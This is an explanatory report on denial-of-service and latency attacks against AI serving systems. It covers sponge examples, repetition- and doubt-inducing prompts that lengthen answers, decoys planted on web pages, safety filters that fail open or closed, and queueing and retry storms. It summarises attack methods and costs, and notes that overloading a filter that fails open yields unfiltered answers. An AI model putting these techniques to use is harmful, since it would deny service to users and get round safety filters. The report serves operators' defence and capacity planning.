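# How deployed AI systems withstand overload and adversarial inputs, and how they fail safely

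## How an AI service handles a request, and what it means to fail safely

An AI service is a program that people reach over a network and that answers their requests by running a trained model. Many such services run large language models, which take in text and produce text. The serving system is the hardware and software that receive requests, divide processors among them and run the model. Serving systems break down for ordinary reasons, such as a dead machine, a wrong setting or more users than the operator planned for. People also break them on purpose. A denial-of-service attack makes a service slow or unavailable to its legitimate users. An adversarial input is one chosen to make an AI system fail, whether by answering wrongly, refusing, or using too much computation.

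No operator can prevent all of this, so part of the design work is deciding which functions keep running when something goes wrong, which stop, and what the user sees in the meantime. This is harder for AI services than for most websites. Serving a web page takes roughly the same amount of computation each time, but two questions of equal length can need very different amounts, and nobody knows how much an answer will need until it ends.

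### One question on its way through a homework helper

A pupil might ask a homework helper shared by several hundred schools, "Why does ice float?" The service uses her login to identify her school and year group. A rate limit rejects the request if her account has recently sent more than a set number. A safety filter then blocks her question if it contains harmful or forbidden content. Such filters are often separate models. The one described in Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* sorts text into hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades each on four levels of severity. Next, a retrieval step searches the school's textbooks and worksheets and copies the best matches into the prompt, which is the full text that the model receives. The prompt also contains the operator's standing instructions, so a four-word question can become a prompt of several thousand words. The request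 waits in a queue, the model produces an answer, and a second safety filter checks it before the pupil sees it.

Real services differ in when they run these checks. OpenAI's toolkit for adding them, introduced in *Quickstart*, lets developers run them before, alongside or after the model. Running a check alongside the model saves time but wastes computation when the check blocks the answer. Many services also stream the reply, showing it piece by piece. The Microsoft service releases each segment as it is ready and stops when the filter finds forbidden content, so a pupil may already have read the first half of an answer that the filter cuts off.

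The helper is invented, but its core matches a Microsoft platform that *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes. In that platform, a gateway receives requests; a load balancer finds healthy machines, groups requests and caps their size; and an inference engine runs the model.

### Tokens, memory and the shared batch

Language models process text in pieces called tokens, which are often a word or part of a word. Anthropic's help page *How large is the Claude API's context window* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, or about 400 tokens a page.

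The model handles a request in two phases, prefill and decode. *GAUSS* (Bharadwaj, Mallick and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a simulator for planning capacity, describes both in detail. During prefill, the model processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel, and the speed of arithmetic limits how fast it can go. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. Each decode step rereads the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, from memory, so memory traffic limits the speed. The answer ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches the maximum output length. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, an overview of the model released in September 2026, gives a maximum of 128,000 tokens, or around 320 pages. An operator whose pupils need only a page or two can set a far lower limit.

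The first thing the pupil notices is the time to first token, the wait between sending her question and seeing the first piece of the answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues calculate it as the time in the queue plus the time for prefill. Prefill gets disproportionately slower as prompts grow. Serving systems commonly cut a long prompt into chunks and slip these in between the decode steps of other requests, so that one long prompt does not freeze everybody else's answers. If the prompt has *s* tokens, of which *c* are already in memory from earlier requests, and each chunk holds Δ tokens, the number of chunks *n* is (*s* − *c*)/Δ, rounded up. The computation then takes

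*a*·*n* + *b*·(*c*·*n* + Δ·*n*(*n* + 1)/2),

where *a* and *b* are constants that engineers measure for each machine. The second term grows with the square of *n* because every chunk must take account of all the text before it. Suppose the helper's usual prompt has 6,000 tokens, including 2,000 of standing instructions that are already in memory, and a chunk holds 500. That makes 8 chunks. If a pupil pastes in most of a book and the prompt reaches 64,000 tokens, there are 124 chunks, and the second term is 121 times as large as before.

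Long prompts also take up memory. For each token, the model computes intermediate values that all later tokens need, and the server stores them in the KV cache (for "keys and values") to avoid recomputing them. *Vesta* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a scheduler for serving systems, reports that a single request of 64,000 tokens takes 10 gigabytes of KV cache on a model named Hy3. At that rate, the pasted book takes as much memory as ten ordinary homework questions. Memory therefore limits how many requests can share a processor more than arithmetic does. The operator cannot reserve the right amount in advance because the cache grows throughout the request and the output length is unknown at the start (*Beyond Binary Priorities*, 2026). When memory runs short, the engine can pause a pupil's request, which stalls her answer mid-sentence. According to *LLM-Emu* (2026), an engine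 such as the widely used vLLM can either move the paused request's cache elsewhere or discard it and recompute it later.

The engine produces a token for each of many requests in the same pass, because reading all the weights to produce one token for one person would waste most of the processor's capacity. Early systems formed a fixed batch and waited for its longest answer to finish, which left the slots for shorter answers idle. The Orca system introduced continuous batching, which keeps the processor busy by letting finished requests leave and waiting requests join after every token. But because users share schedulers and cache space, they can also affect one another. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) notes that requests needing a lot of computation slow down other users' requests on the same machine.

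Two newer uses of models, reasoning and agents, lengthen requests further. A reasoning model produces working before its answer, and each token of that working needs its own decode step and space in the cache. An agent is a program that calls a model in a loop. It carries out the action the model proposes, such as a search, adds the result to the text and sends the whole text back. Caching reduces the need to reprocess the repeated text. In the production records that Zou and colleagues examined, 80.6% of agents' requests could reuse at least nine tenths of their prompt from earlier turns.

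### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers of dependable systems use the terms fault, error and failure for successive stages of a breakdown. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault as the cause of an error. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is the event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service.

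Suppose a teacher uploads a worksheet with the misprint "ice is denser than water." The misprint is a fault, which stays dormant until a pupil asks about ice. When the retrieval step copies the sentence into the prompt, the system contains an error. The service fails if the model relies on that sentence and gives the pupil a wrong explanation. If the model ignores it, the error disappears when the request ends, without affecting the pupil. Many errors end without causing a failure, and most defences in a serving system are designed to make this happen more often.

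The failure of one component acts as a fault in the next. Ranganathan and colleagues describe requests that ran so long that the front end returned a timeout, although the machines behind it later finished the work successfully. An engineer who looked only at the inference engine would have found nothing wrong. Avižienis and colleagues also treat an attack as a fault, a malicious one from outside that can do harm only where the system already has a vulnerability. In the homework helper, a missing limit on output length would be such a vulnerability.

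When an AI service fails, users lose either availability or integrity. The helper loses availability when its answer comes late or not at all, and integrity when its answer is wrong or harmful. Researchers on attacks against AI use the words this way, among them Gu and colleagues, who follow the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. (Avižienis and colleagues reserve "integrity" for the absence of improper changes to the system itself, and would class a wrong answer as a content failure.) A pupil sees at once that no answer has come, but a wrong answer looks just like a right one. A latency attack is an adversarial input that raises the time, energy or computation needed for an answer. It may leave the answer itself unchanged, so an operator who monitors only the quality of answers may miss it.

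### Carrying on, cutting back and stopping

Fault tolerance is the ability to keep giving correct service when a component has failed. The helper might run two copies of its model on separate machines. When one machine dies, the load balancer sends all requests to the other, and the pupils notice nothing. This works as long as the copies fail independently. If the operator installs the same wrong setting on both machines, it disables both. If an adversarial input ties up the first copy, an automatic retry sends the same input to the second.

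A system that no longer has the capacity for its full service can avoid collapse through graceful degradation, a planned reduction in features or quality that keeps the essential service running. On the evening before an exam, the helper might first shorten its answers, then switch to a smaller model, and finally offer only the matching textbook pages with no model at all. Each of these is a degraded mode if someone has defined and tested it beforehand. The smaller model and the textbook pages are also fallbacks, which the system uses when its normal path is unavailable. Commercial services already expect their customers to plan for this. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* warns developers that the model's safety classifiers can decline a request, and points them to options for retrying it on another Claude model. A system can also use load shedding, which means deliberately rejecting some requests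 so that the rest get through.

A helper that keeps getting slower for everyone also offers reduced service, but nobody chose that reduction, and it may most affect the pupils who most need help. Avižienis and colleagues expect a system to tell its users when it enters a degraded mode. This matters more than usual for an AI service, because a pupil who does not know that a weaker model is answering will trust it as much as the normal one. The measure that kept the service available will then have somewhat reduced its integrity without her knowledge.

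Safety filters can also fail, and the designer has to decide what happens to requests when they do. A filter fails open if requests pass through unchecked, and fails closed if the system blocks them. As documented in April 2026, the Microsoft service still completes a request when the filter is down or too slow. The reply carries the normal success code, and only an error entry in an accompanying field shows that the text was not checked. The OpenAI toolkit also continues by default when a check cannot run, and reports that the check found no violation. Its documentation calls this default "fail-safe" and the stricter alternative, which raises an error, "fail-secure". The gateway from LangWatch, a maker of monitoring tools for language models, fails closed by default. If its output check is unavailable, the user gets an error message instead of the answer, unless the operator has switched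 that off for low-stakes traffic.

A school that buys a product "with safety filters" cannot tell from that phrase what its pupils will see if the filter fails. The company that builds the product can withhold any answer that carries Microsoft's error entry, which marks a filter failure. This is simple when the answer arrives whole, but harder with streaming, because part of the text may be on the screen before the failure is detected.

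OpenAI's use of "fail-safe" conflicts with the older engineering sense. Avižienis and colleagues define a fail-safe system as one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. A failure is minor when its harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service. By that measure, a homework helper whose output filter has broken should usually stop, giving up availability to protect integrity. The pupil loses an explanation of why ice floats, which she can find in her textbook, but no child receives an unchecked harmful answer.

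The same reasoning can favour failing open elsewhere in the chain. If the rate limit fails closed, a broken counter locks several hundred schools out of a service that was otherwise working. If it fails open, the schools can keep using the helper, which is fine on an ordinary evening but leaves it unprotected if an attack comes. Attackers can exploit either choice. Overloading a filter that fails open gets them unfiltered answers, while overloading one that fails closed shuts down the whole helper.

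Giving no answer can also be a serious failure. If a pupil writes to the helper late at night about hurting herself and gets an error page because the filter is down, the system has failed closed but not safely. The fallback has to be something that works without the filter or the model, such as a fixed page with a helpline number and the name of a member of staff.

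## Theory: threat models, and when an expensive input becomes an outage

A threat model specifies who might attack a system, through which channel, with what knowledge and resources, and why. Without one, a measured slowdown is hard to interpret. A prompt that almost anyone can send to a public service and a pattern projected in front of a car's camera might both slow a system tenfold, but Gu and colleagues point out that they are not equally practical threats.

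### Who might attack a homework helper

An outsider without an account can reach only the parts of the helper that run before login, so they must either flood the login page or steal some accounts first. A paying customer, such as a company that builds its own product on the same service, can legitimately send long and frequent requests. Wasting computation costs the customer money if they pay by the token, but nothing extra if they pay a flat fee.

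A curious pupil with little knowledge and no budget may still be able to mount an attack. Gu and colleagues separate the resources needed to develop an attack once from those needed to deliver it each time. A pupil who copies a prompt from a video only has to deliver it, which takes a few seconds of typing.

An attacker can also plant text on a web page or in a shared worksheet without ever logging in to the helper. The helper's retrieval step then copies that text into the prompts of pupils who ask ordinary questions. A limit on requests per account does little against this, because each pupil may have asked only once. However, the attacker cannot choose when the attack happens or be sure that any question will retrieve the document.

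Attackers also differ in what they know. Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker has the model's weights, grey-box if the attacker knows the design but not the exact weights, and black-box if the attacker can only send inputs and observe the responses. If the helper runs on a model with public weights, an attacker can develop a white-box attack on their own hardware before trying it on the live service. Even a black-box attacker can time the responses and keep the inputs that take longest. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and changes the attack to get around it.

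*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes harm to providers, who lose capacity and money, and to users, who get slower answers and higher bills. Some attackers want the computation for themselves. In LeechHijack, an attack covered in the survey, somebody else's agent does the attacker's work while its output looks normal. An attacker's aim affects how much they will pay. Someone who wants free computation will stop when the attack costs more than it yields, but someone who wants the helper down on the evening before an exam may not care about the price.

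An overload can also happen without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the launch of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. It drew a huge number of users, and its operators had underestimated how much computation the reasoning would take, so the service ran out of capacity. The calculations below apply equally to this kind of overload and to an attack.

### Volume and work amplification

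The oldest form of denial of service is a flood, in which the attacker sends more requests than the service can handle. Each request may be ordinary, so operators rely on rate limits. Attackers can get around these limits with work amplification, in which a few requests of normal size and appearance make the system do far more work than such requests usually need.

Gu and colleagues measure amplification by dividing the work an adversarial input causes by the median work for ordinary inputs of the same visible size, on the same model, settings and hardware. The work might be tokens, energy or seconds. If the helper usually writes 300 tokens and a short question makes it write 3,000, the amplification is 10, and a pupil allowed 30 questions an hour can use as much decoding as 300 ordinary questions. The pasted book from the previous section does not count as amplification under this definition,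 because its size is visible from outside and a simple length check can stop it.

The ratio depends heavily on how the system handles ordinary inputs. DeepSloth, an attack on image classifiers that normally send only their harder pictures to the cloud, forced nearly all pictures there and raised the average response time to about 11 milliseconds on each of two datasets. That was roughly 22 times the normal time on the first dataset but only 1.5 times on the second, where most pictures already went to the cloud. A large ratio can therefore reflect a short normal response time, and more work does not always take proportionally more time.

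### When a slow stage makes a late answer

To connect amplification with failure, Gu and colleagues use a first-order model. Suppose a request normally takes time *T* and passes through its stages one after another. One stage accounts for a share *f* of that time, and an attack makes this stage take *A* times as long. The other stages still take (1 − *f*)*T*, and the amplified one now takes *fAT*, so the total grows by a factor of

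1 + *f*(*A* − 1).

If the answer is useless after a deadline *D*, the attack succeeds only when

*A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1)/*f*.

Suppose the helper normally finishes an answer in 4 seconds, the pupil's browser gives up after 20, and decode takes three quarters of the normal time. The threshold for a timeout is then a decode slowdown of 1 + (20/4 − 1)/0.75, or about 6.3 times, because the other stages take 1 second, which leaves 19 for a decode stage that normally takes 3. At 100 tokens a second, a normal answer has 300 tokens, and the attacker has to push it beyond 1,900. The retrieval step might take a tenth of the normal time, so an attacker would have to slow it by a factor of 41 to cause a timeout.

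Gu and colleagues list six conditions that decide whether amplifying one stage matters to the whole system. The first is the share *f*, provided the stage lies on the critical path, the chain of steps that the answer has to wait for. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which develops an attack on camera software for self-driving cars, shows how much this share can matter.

Object-tracking software first detects the objects in each video frame and then tracks them from frame to frame. When an object disappears, the software keeps its track for a while in case something such as a passing lorry is hiding it. SlowTrack makes small changes to the images so that the detector reports phantom objects, first in one region of the picture and then in another. The tracker can't match the new phantoms to existing tracks, so it starts a track for each and keeps the old tracks too. If the detector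 can report up to *N* objects per frame and the tracker keeps the tracks of lost objects for *R* frames, up to *RN* tracks can accumulate. Comparing them all with up to *N* new detections takes up to *RN*² comparisons per frame.

Ma and colleagues tried this on 24 combinations of tracking system, dataset and graphics card. On average, tracking time increased by 453.8 times its normal value, but the time for the whole pipeline increased by only 28.4 times. If the formula holds for these averages, tracking normally takes about 6% of the total time. Individual results varied widely. With FairMOT on driving videos, tracking time rose by 2,648 times its normal value and pipeline time by 51. With BoT-SORT on another dataset and the same card, tracking time rose by only 52 times, but pipeline time rose by 23, nearly half as much as with FairMOT, because tracking was a far larger part of BoT-SORT's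 normal pipeline time.

Every stage also has a ceiling on its work, and if that ceiling is below the threshold, no attack on that stage can make a request miss its deadline. With an output limit of 1,500 tokens, decode in the helper can grow at most fivefold, and the worst answer takes 16 seconds. At the 128,000-token limit that some current models allow, it could take over 21 minutes. Operators often leave such limits high. A study of 1,455 public translation models, which Gu and colleagues cite, found that 1,370 had a limit of 500 to 600 tokens, far above the length of a typical translation. When an attack reaches the limit, its reported strength is roughly the limit divided by the normal length, so it depends more on the operator's settings than on the attacker's skill.

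Existing caps and timeouts may change the kind of failure. A pupil whose answer stops at 1,500 tokens gets it on time, but perhaps without the last step of the solution. Gu and colleagues report a more severe case, the AESOP attack on a chain of models, in which the defences left the operator to choose between a collapse in throughput and discarding 96.7% of the data. Fixed work budgets have the same drawback, and later experiments measure how much useful work is lost under them.

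In some systems, the effects of an attack also build up. When researchers ran the SlowTrack attack on a small computer of the kind used in robots and vehicles, the average number of stored tracks rose from 20.5 to 1,677.7, and tracking time rose from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds. Work can build up similarly in a chat service that sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn, because one overlong answer makes every later prompt longer. Operators of such systems can learn more from how long recovery takes after an attack ends than from the delay of any single request.

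The harm a late result causes depends on how the rest of the system uses it. Ma and colleagues inserted the delays they had measured into a simulation of Apollo, Baidu's driving software. The car crashed in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks and none without an attack. They tested only two traffic scenes, with ten runs each per tracking system. They also had the detector's weights and altered the digital images directly, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on a real road. A car that stopped safely when its perception fell behind might avoid the crash and lose only availability. In the helper, a late reply to a pupil in distress could be much worse than a late explanation of ice, which is a nuisance.

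The sixth condition is that users share processors, so an attacker's request may finish in good time while other people's wait. Gu and colleagues describe GateDrain, an attack on systems in which small devices pass difficult inputs to a shared cloud model. The attack raised demand on the cloud by a factor of 2.16. It raised innocent users' tail latency (p99), the response time that 99% of their requests do not exceed, by a factor of between 2.26 and 12.8, depending on the pattern of arrivals.

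### Why waiting times climb near full capacity

Queueing theory explains how a modest rise in demand can have such a large effect. In the simplest queue, requests arrive at random at an average rate λ, and one server handles them in order at an average rate μ. The time that each request needs varies randomly too, following an exponential distribution. The mean time from arrival to completion is then

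1/(μ − λ).

Suppose a server can handle 10 requests per second. If 8 arrive per second, the mean response time is 0.5 seconds. If 9.5 arrive, it is 2 seconds, so 19% more requests make the mean response time four times as long. At 9.9 it is 10 seconds. Random arrivals come in bunches, and the server cannot use earlier idle time to process later requests. It can clear a backlog only with its spare capacity, which falls from 2 requests per second to 0.5 when arrivals rise from 8 to 9.5.

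Uneven requests make the wait longer still. Mitzenmacher and Shahout (2025), in *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs*, give figures in units of the average service time. At 95% load, a request in the simplest queue takes 20 units on average. If a few requests are far longer than the rest, it takes 58. The general rule, known as the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, gives the mean wait before service as

λ*E*[*S*²]/(2(1 − ρ)),

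where *S* is the service time, *E*[*S*²] the average of its square, and ρ the fraction of time that the server is busy. Because of the square, a few very long requests count for a great deal.

Work amplification does the most damage here. Suppose the server receives 8 requests per second, and one in a hundred, or about five a minute, needs 20 times the usual work. The load rises from 80% to 95%, and the mean response time rises from 0.5 to about 8.4 seconds. The higher load alone would raise it to about 2.5 seconds. The rest of the increase comes from ordinary requests waiting behind the long ones, each of which occupies the server for 2 seconds on average while 16 more requests arrive.

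A scheduler could serve the shortest requests first. Mitzenmacher and Shahout show that at 95% load, with exponential service times, this would cut the mean time in the system from 20 units to 5.5 if the scheduler knew the lengths, and to 8.3 if it had only rough predictions. The worst mistake is to take a long request for a short one, because the long request then blocks all the short ones behind it. An adversarial input that looks ordinary is likely to cause this mistake.

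### How batching changes the calculation

A language-model server differs from the simple queue because it processes requests together in a batch, and new requests wait only when the KV cache has filled the memory. Its capacity in requests per second is not fixed, because long prompts and answers lower it.

Nie, Si and Zhou (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference*, work out the capacity by adding up the memory that a request holds during each pass of the model until it finishes. For a prompt of *s* tokens, processed in chunks of Δ, and an answer of *o* tokens, the sum is

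*g* = [*s*(1 + *s*/Δ) + 2*so* + *o*(*o* + 1)]/2.

The three terms cover the prompt while the server reads it in, the prompt while the answer grows, and the answer itself. If the server has room for *M* tokens, each pass takes τ seconds, and *G* is the average of *g* over all requests, the server can complete

μ = *M*/(τ*G*)

requests per second. If more than that arrive, the queue grows without limit under any scheduling policy.

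The answer's own term grows with the square of its length, so *g* grows faster than the answer does. With a 500-token prompt and 500-token chunks, lengthening the answer from 300 to 1,900 tokens (6.3 times) multiplies *g* by 14. With the helper's 6,000-token prompt, the same change multiplies *g* by only 7, because the prompt already takes up most of the memory.

Nie and colleagues tested the formula on a graphics processor running a model with 8 billion parameters. With prompts and answers of equal average length, they predicted a limit of 3.26 requests per second and measured 3.39. The queue usually stayed at five requests or fewer at 3 arrivals per second, and grew steadily at 5 arrivals per second. For other mixes, the error reached about 8%, and the formula sometimes overestimated the limit. With prompts twice as long as answers, the prediction was 3.96 and the measurement 3.65, so the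 queue would have kept growing for an operator who planned for the predicted rate. The formula also assumes a stable mix of requests, which an attacker can change, and it does not give the waiting time below the limit.

### Overloads that outlast their cause

In the queues described so far, a backlog clears once demand falls. Real systems may stay overloaded even then, because of retries. A program that gets no answer within a set time, called the timeout, usually sends its request again. This helps when a message was lost, but it adds work when the server is only slow.

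*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examines such failures in public incident reports from cloud companies. A metastable failure is an overload that continues after its trigger has gone, because something in the system keeps it going. In an example from the paper's conference talk, a service can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. Interference from another program cuts its capacity to 600. Requests time out and users' programs retry them, doubling the load to 1,400 in what engineers call a retry storm. When the interference ends and capacity returns to 1,000, the load is still 1,400.

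The tipping point depends on the timeout. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that handles 10 requests per second and normally receives 9.5, with a timeout of 9 seconds and three retries. Once about 90 requests are waiting, a new request has to wait about 9 seconds, so most new requests time out and the server spends its time on requests whose senders have stopped waiting. After a 200-second surge, the queue stayed full for at least another 600 seconds. Without retries, a backlog of 100 requests would have drained in about 200 seconds. When Alvaro and colleagues cut arrivals to 8 per second after the surge, the system recovered quickly.

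A server with plenty of spare capacity can still fail this way. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a server running at half its capacity, with a 5-second timeout and five retries. After a ten-minute surge, it stayed stuck for the remaining half hour of the simulation. Its queue had room for 150 requests, or 15 seconds of work. When the queue had room for only 35 requests, or 3.5 seconds of work, the server recovered, because requests that got into the queue could usually finish before they timed out.

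A post on Marc's Blog (2021) explains that adding retries lowers the daily error rate, so an engineer who watches that number will think the system has improved, even though a small outage can now more easily become a retry storm. In the incidents that Huang and colleagues collected, retries sustained more than half of the failures, and engineers used load shedding in over 55% of the recoveries.

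Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that shedding load treats the symptom, while the fault lies in how individually sensible parts interact. Client retries and a server working through its queue are both meant to help recovery, but each makes recovery harder for the other. They simulated a server that could handle 35 requests per step and normally received 30, and a long enough surge made it collapse permanently. Having clients wait progressively longer between retries prevented this without turning away any users, as did having the server handle original requests before retries. They prefer the second change because it adds no delay.

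That remedy requires the server to recognise a retry. It can do so when a program resends a request with the same label, but when an impatient pupil retypes her question, the question looks like a new request. Load shedding works in both cases, so an operator has reason to keep it available even after improving the retry rules.

A metastable failure lets a short attack cause a long outage. The attacker only has to trigger the overload, because retries from legitimate users then sustain it. A limit that stops the attacker after ten minutes may come too late to prevent the outage. Isaacs and colleagues count a widely reported outage at OpenAI among recent metastable failures, so the problem extends beyond older kinds of cloud service.

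### What calculation leaves open

The deadline formula requires a normal response time, each stage's share, a deadline and a ceiling. Gu and colleagues found that few attack studies report these, so readers usually cannot tell whether a published amplification factor would matter in a particular service. Operators can measure the normal response time and the stage shares on their own systems, although averages will hide requests that were already close to the deadline.

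The helper's output limit might allow an answer 400 times the normal length, but an operator can't tell from that limit alone whether an attacker could find a question that makes that particular model produce one. Gu and colleagues describe an independent test of four attacks on object detectors in which the attacks did not transfer between versions or sizes of the same detector. Whether attacks on language models transfer better has to be tested by experiment.

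The queueing models leave out load balancers, competition between programs for the same processor, and other features of real systems. Isaacs and colleagues repeated their simulated failure on a skeleton service running on Amazon's infrastructure. The service got stuck there too, but after the surge the share of retries among its requests was 20% higher than in the simulation, and they did not yet know why. They use the mathematical model, which takes seconds to run, to choose which settings to simulate. They expect operators to believe the result only after a stress test on the real service.

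## Experiments with inputs that exhaust computing capacity

Most experiments with latency attacks measure how much more work a model does on the attacker's request. Far fewer measure how long other users wait, although that delay is what makes the attack a denial of service. Studies disagree most sharply about whether one user's very long answer delays other users at all.

### Sponge examples

Research on these attacks began before chatbots were common. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) observed that two inputs of the same size can need very different amounts of time and energy to process. They searched for inputs at the high end of that range and called them sponge examples because they soak up energy.

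Text inputs create extra work by increasing the number of tokens a model must process. A rare 16-letter word might take four tokens, and a single typing error can raise that to seven. Image models set many of their intermediate values to zero, and some chips save time and energy by skipping multiplications by zero. A sponge image produces fewer zeros, so these chips can skip fewer multiplications.

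Sponge examples often made language models of that period use 30 times as much energy and take 30 times as long to respond, while image models slowed much less. A 50-character text raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. That 6,000-fold increase is so large in large part because the normal response time was very short. Shumailov and colleagues also assumed that attackers could send requests at an unlimited rate.

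Later work confirms part of this result and narrows the rest. In *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, Müller and Quiring (2024) rebuilt the image attacks for seven image classifiers and obtained shares of non-zero values within 0.04 of the original results on average. The effect was modest. On the classifier ResNet-18, sponge images raised the share of non-zero values from about 59%, the figure for ordinary photographs, to 67%. Pictures of almost uniform colour reached 71% without any search. A flat picture contains no pattern for the model's filters to respond to, so their outputs cluster close to zero, and the next step often shifts the whole cluster just above it. More non-zero values may not delay the answer, however, because ordinary graphics processors generally do not skip zeros automatically, as Gu and colleagues point out.

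The text attacks have carried over less well to current models. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that modern ways of splitting text into tokens tolerate typing errors better, and that some older attacks exploited a component that most of today's language models lack. In its tests on eight newer models, the sponge search did badly on several unless it could make many queries, although it beat the paper's own attack on the small model Llama 3.2 at the lowest budgets. According to the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), the search can also take prohibitively long without access to the model's weights, partly because the target responds more slowly as the inputs improve.

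### Keeping a model from finishing

Attacks on current language models mostly try to lengthen the answer. The model stops when it produces an end marker, so the attacker has to make that marker unlikely and keep it unlikely for thousands of steps. Suppose, as a simplification, that the marker has the same probability *p* at every step. The average answer then has 1/*p* tokens. If the homework helper's answers average 300 tokens, *p* is 1 in 300, and an attacker who wants 3,000 tokens has to reduce it to 1 in 3,000. With an output limit of *B* tokens, the average becomes

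(1 − (1 − *p*)ᴮ)/*p*,

which can never exceed *B*.

Earlier methods such as Engorgio use the model's weights to find prompts that lower the probability that the model ends its answer. This becomes difficult as the answer grows, because the prompt has less effect on what the model does thousands of tokens later. *LoopLLM* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by inducing repetition. Once a model is in a loop, the most likely next token is the one that continues it, so the repetition sustains itself. On 12 open-source and 2 commercial models, LoopLLM reached over 90% of the maximum output length, compared with 20% for earlier methods.

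Attackers can also prolong a reasoning model's answers by exploiting the fact that it often rechecks its own work. The attack in *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) makes the model begin with a short expression of doubt, and strengthens the influence of that opening at later points where the model considers trying something else. It made answers up to 31.5 times as long with access to the model's weights, and up to 18.5 times as long without it. In failed attempts, Miao and colleagues found that the doubtful opening had little influence on later steps.

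ThinkTrap never needs the model's weights. Its search program uses only the length of each reply to improve prompts of 20 tokens. Li and colleagues tested it on eight models through public services, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and cut off every reply at 4,096 tokens. On four models, the search used only 10,000 tokens to find a prompt whose reply reached this limit. On the others, it needed up to 100,000. In the examples they give, the search cost between 2 and 44 US cents.

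Such prompts work only on some models. When given prompts developed for one Llama model with 8 billion parameters, other Llama models produced fewer than 800 tokens. Models of different designs fine-tuned on the same answers from DeepSeek R1 often produced more than 4,096. The weakness therefore seems to come more from the fine-tuning data than from the model's design. If an operator's backup model learned from the same data as the main one, a single prompt may occupy both.

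*Crabs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoDoS, an attack that also needs no access to the model's weights. It expands a request into a branching tree of further tasks, and it increased response latency more than 250-fold. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) says that operators can detect AutoDoS prompts fairly easily because they are very long and make explicit demands about length.

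An attacker may be able to cause excessive generation without a search program. *NaturalSloth* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of ordinary-looking instructions that ask for impractical and meaningless tasks. These alone caused excessive generation across a wide range of open and commercial models. Wang and colleagues tested 1,000 variants of plain instructions on Qwen3-8B, and the answers were on average 11.8 times as long as the prompts. This ratio compares an answer with its own prompt, so it does not measure work amplification. Preparing plain instructions cost 100 to 500 times less than optimising prompts by computer.

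Filters that look for gibberish catch some optimised prompts but not instructions in ordinary language. The operator also has to consider intent, since a pupil who asks the homework helper for an absurdly large piece of work may be attacking it, joking, or hoping to have a whole project written for her.

Attackers can also make a reasoning model generate more reasoning before it answers. ReasoningBomb (2026) does this with short, natural-looking questions. Gu and colleagues mention a report of one innocuous-looking prompt that triggered tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. In OverThink, by Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), the attacker instead plants a decoy problem on a web page. When a user's ordinary question leads the model to that page, the model also works on the decoy, using up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens as usual. The user pays for the extra tokens if the service charges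 by use.

Li and colleagues tested a simpler version of the decoy idea, in which the attacker tries to lengthen a model's answers just by asking difficult, open-ended questions. It had moderate success on some models but often failed on others, including DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.2.

### What the large factors measure

As with the public translation models described earlier, these multipliers depend heavily on the output limit. If LoopLLM made the homework helper's answers reach 90% of the limit, they would be 4.5 times the normal length with a 1,500-token limit and 384 times the normal length with a 128,000-token limit.

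A low limit can also hide differences between attacks. Suppose one attack reduces the probability of the end marker to 1 in 10,000 and a stronger one reduces it to 1 in a million. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the formula gives average answers of about 3,360 and 4,090 tokens, so the attacks look similar. With a limit of 32,768, the averages are about 9,600 and 32,200. ThinkTrap's tests on commercial services used the lower limit, so they show that the answers reach 4,096 tokens, but not how much longer they would have been with a higher limit.

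The length of the normal answer affects the factor just as much, because researchers divide by it. Miao and colleagues obtained their factor of 31.5 on GSM-8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems that need only a few steps. The same long answer would give a much smaller factor on a problem that normally takes pages of working.

The useful figures for an operator are the length of a normal answer, the limit, and the fraction of attempts that reach that limit. With these, the operator can calculate the factor for any other limit and use the deadline formula to check whether the attacker's own request would time out. Neither the figures nor these calculations show what happens to other users.

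### Why a long answer may delay only the attacker

Wang and colleagues tested the effect on other users directly and found surprisingly little. They ran Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor with the vLLM engine and kept 16 requests in progress at a time. They then replaced a growing share of the ordinary requests with adversarial ones from LoopLLM. When 50 to 75% of the requests were adversarial, the total response time for the remaining users rose by only 3 to 5.7%, and their time to first token hardly changed. (Wang and colleagues also describe this as a rise from 7 to 8 seconds. That would be 14%, so they have presumably rounded the seconds.)

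Continuous batching is credited with confining most of the delay to the attacker's own request. An adversarial request holds one place in the batch for a long time, while short requests keep passing through the other places.

Wang and colleagues support this with an estimate that, in a batch with *B* places, one adversarial request lengthens another user's wait by about 1/*B* of the time needed to process the adversarial prompt. With 16 places and a prompt that takes 100 milliseconds to process, the added wait is about 6 milliseconds, however long the answer becomes.

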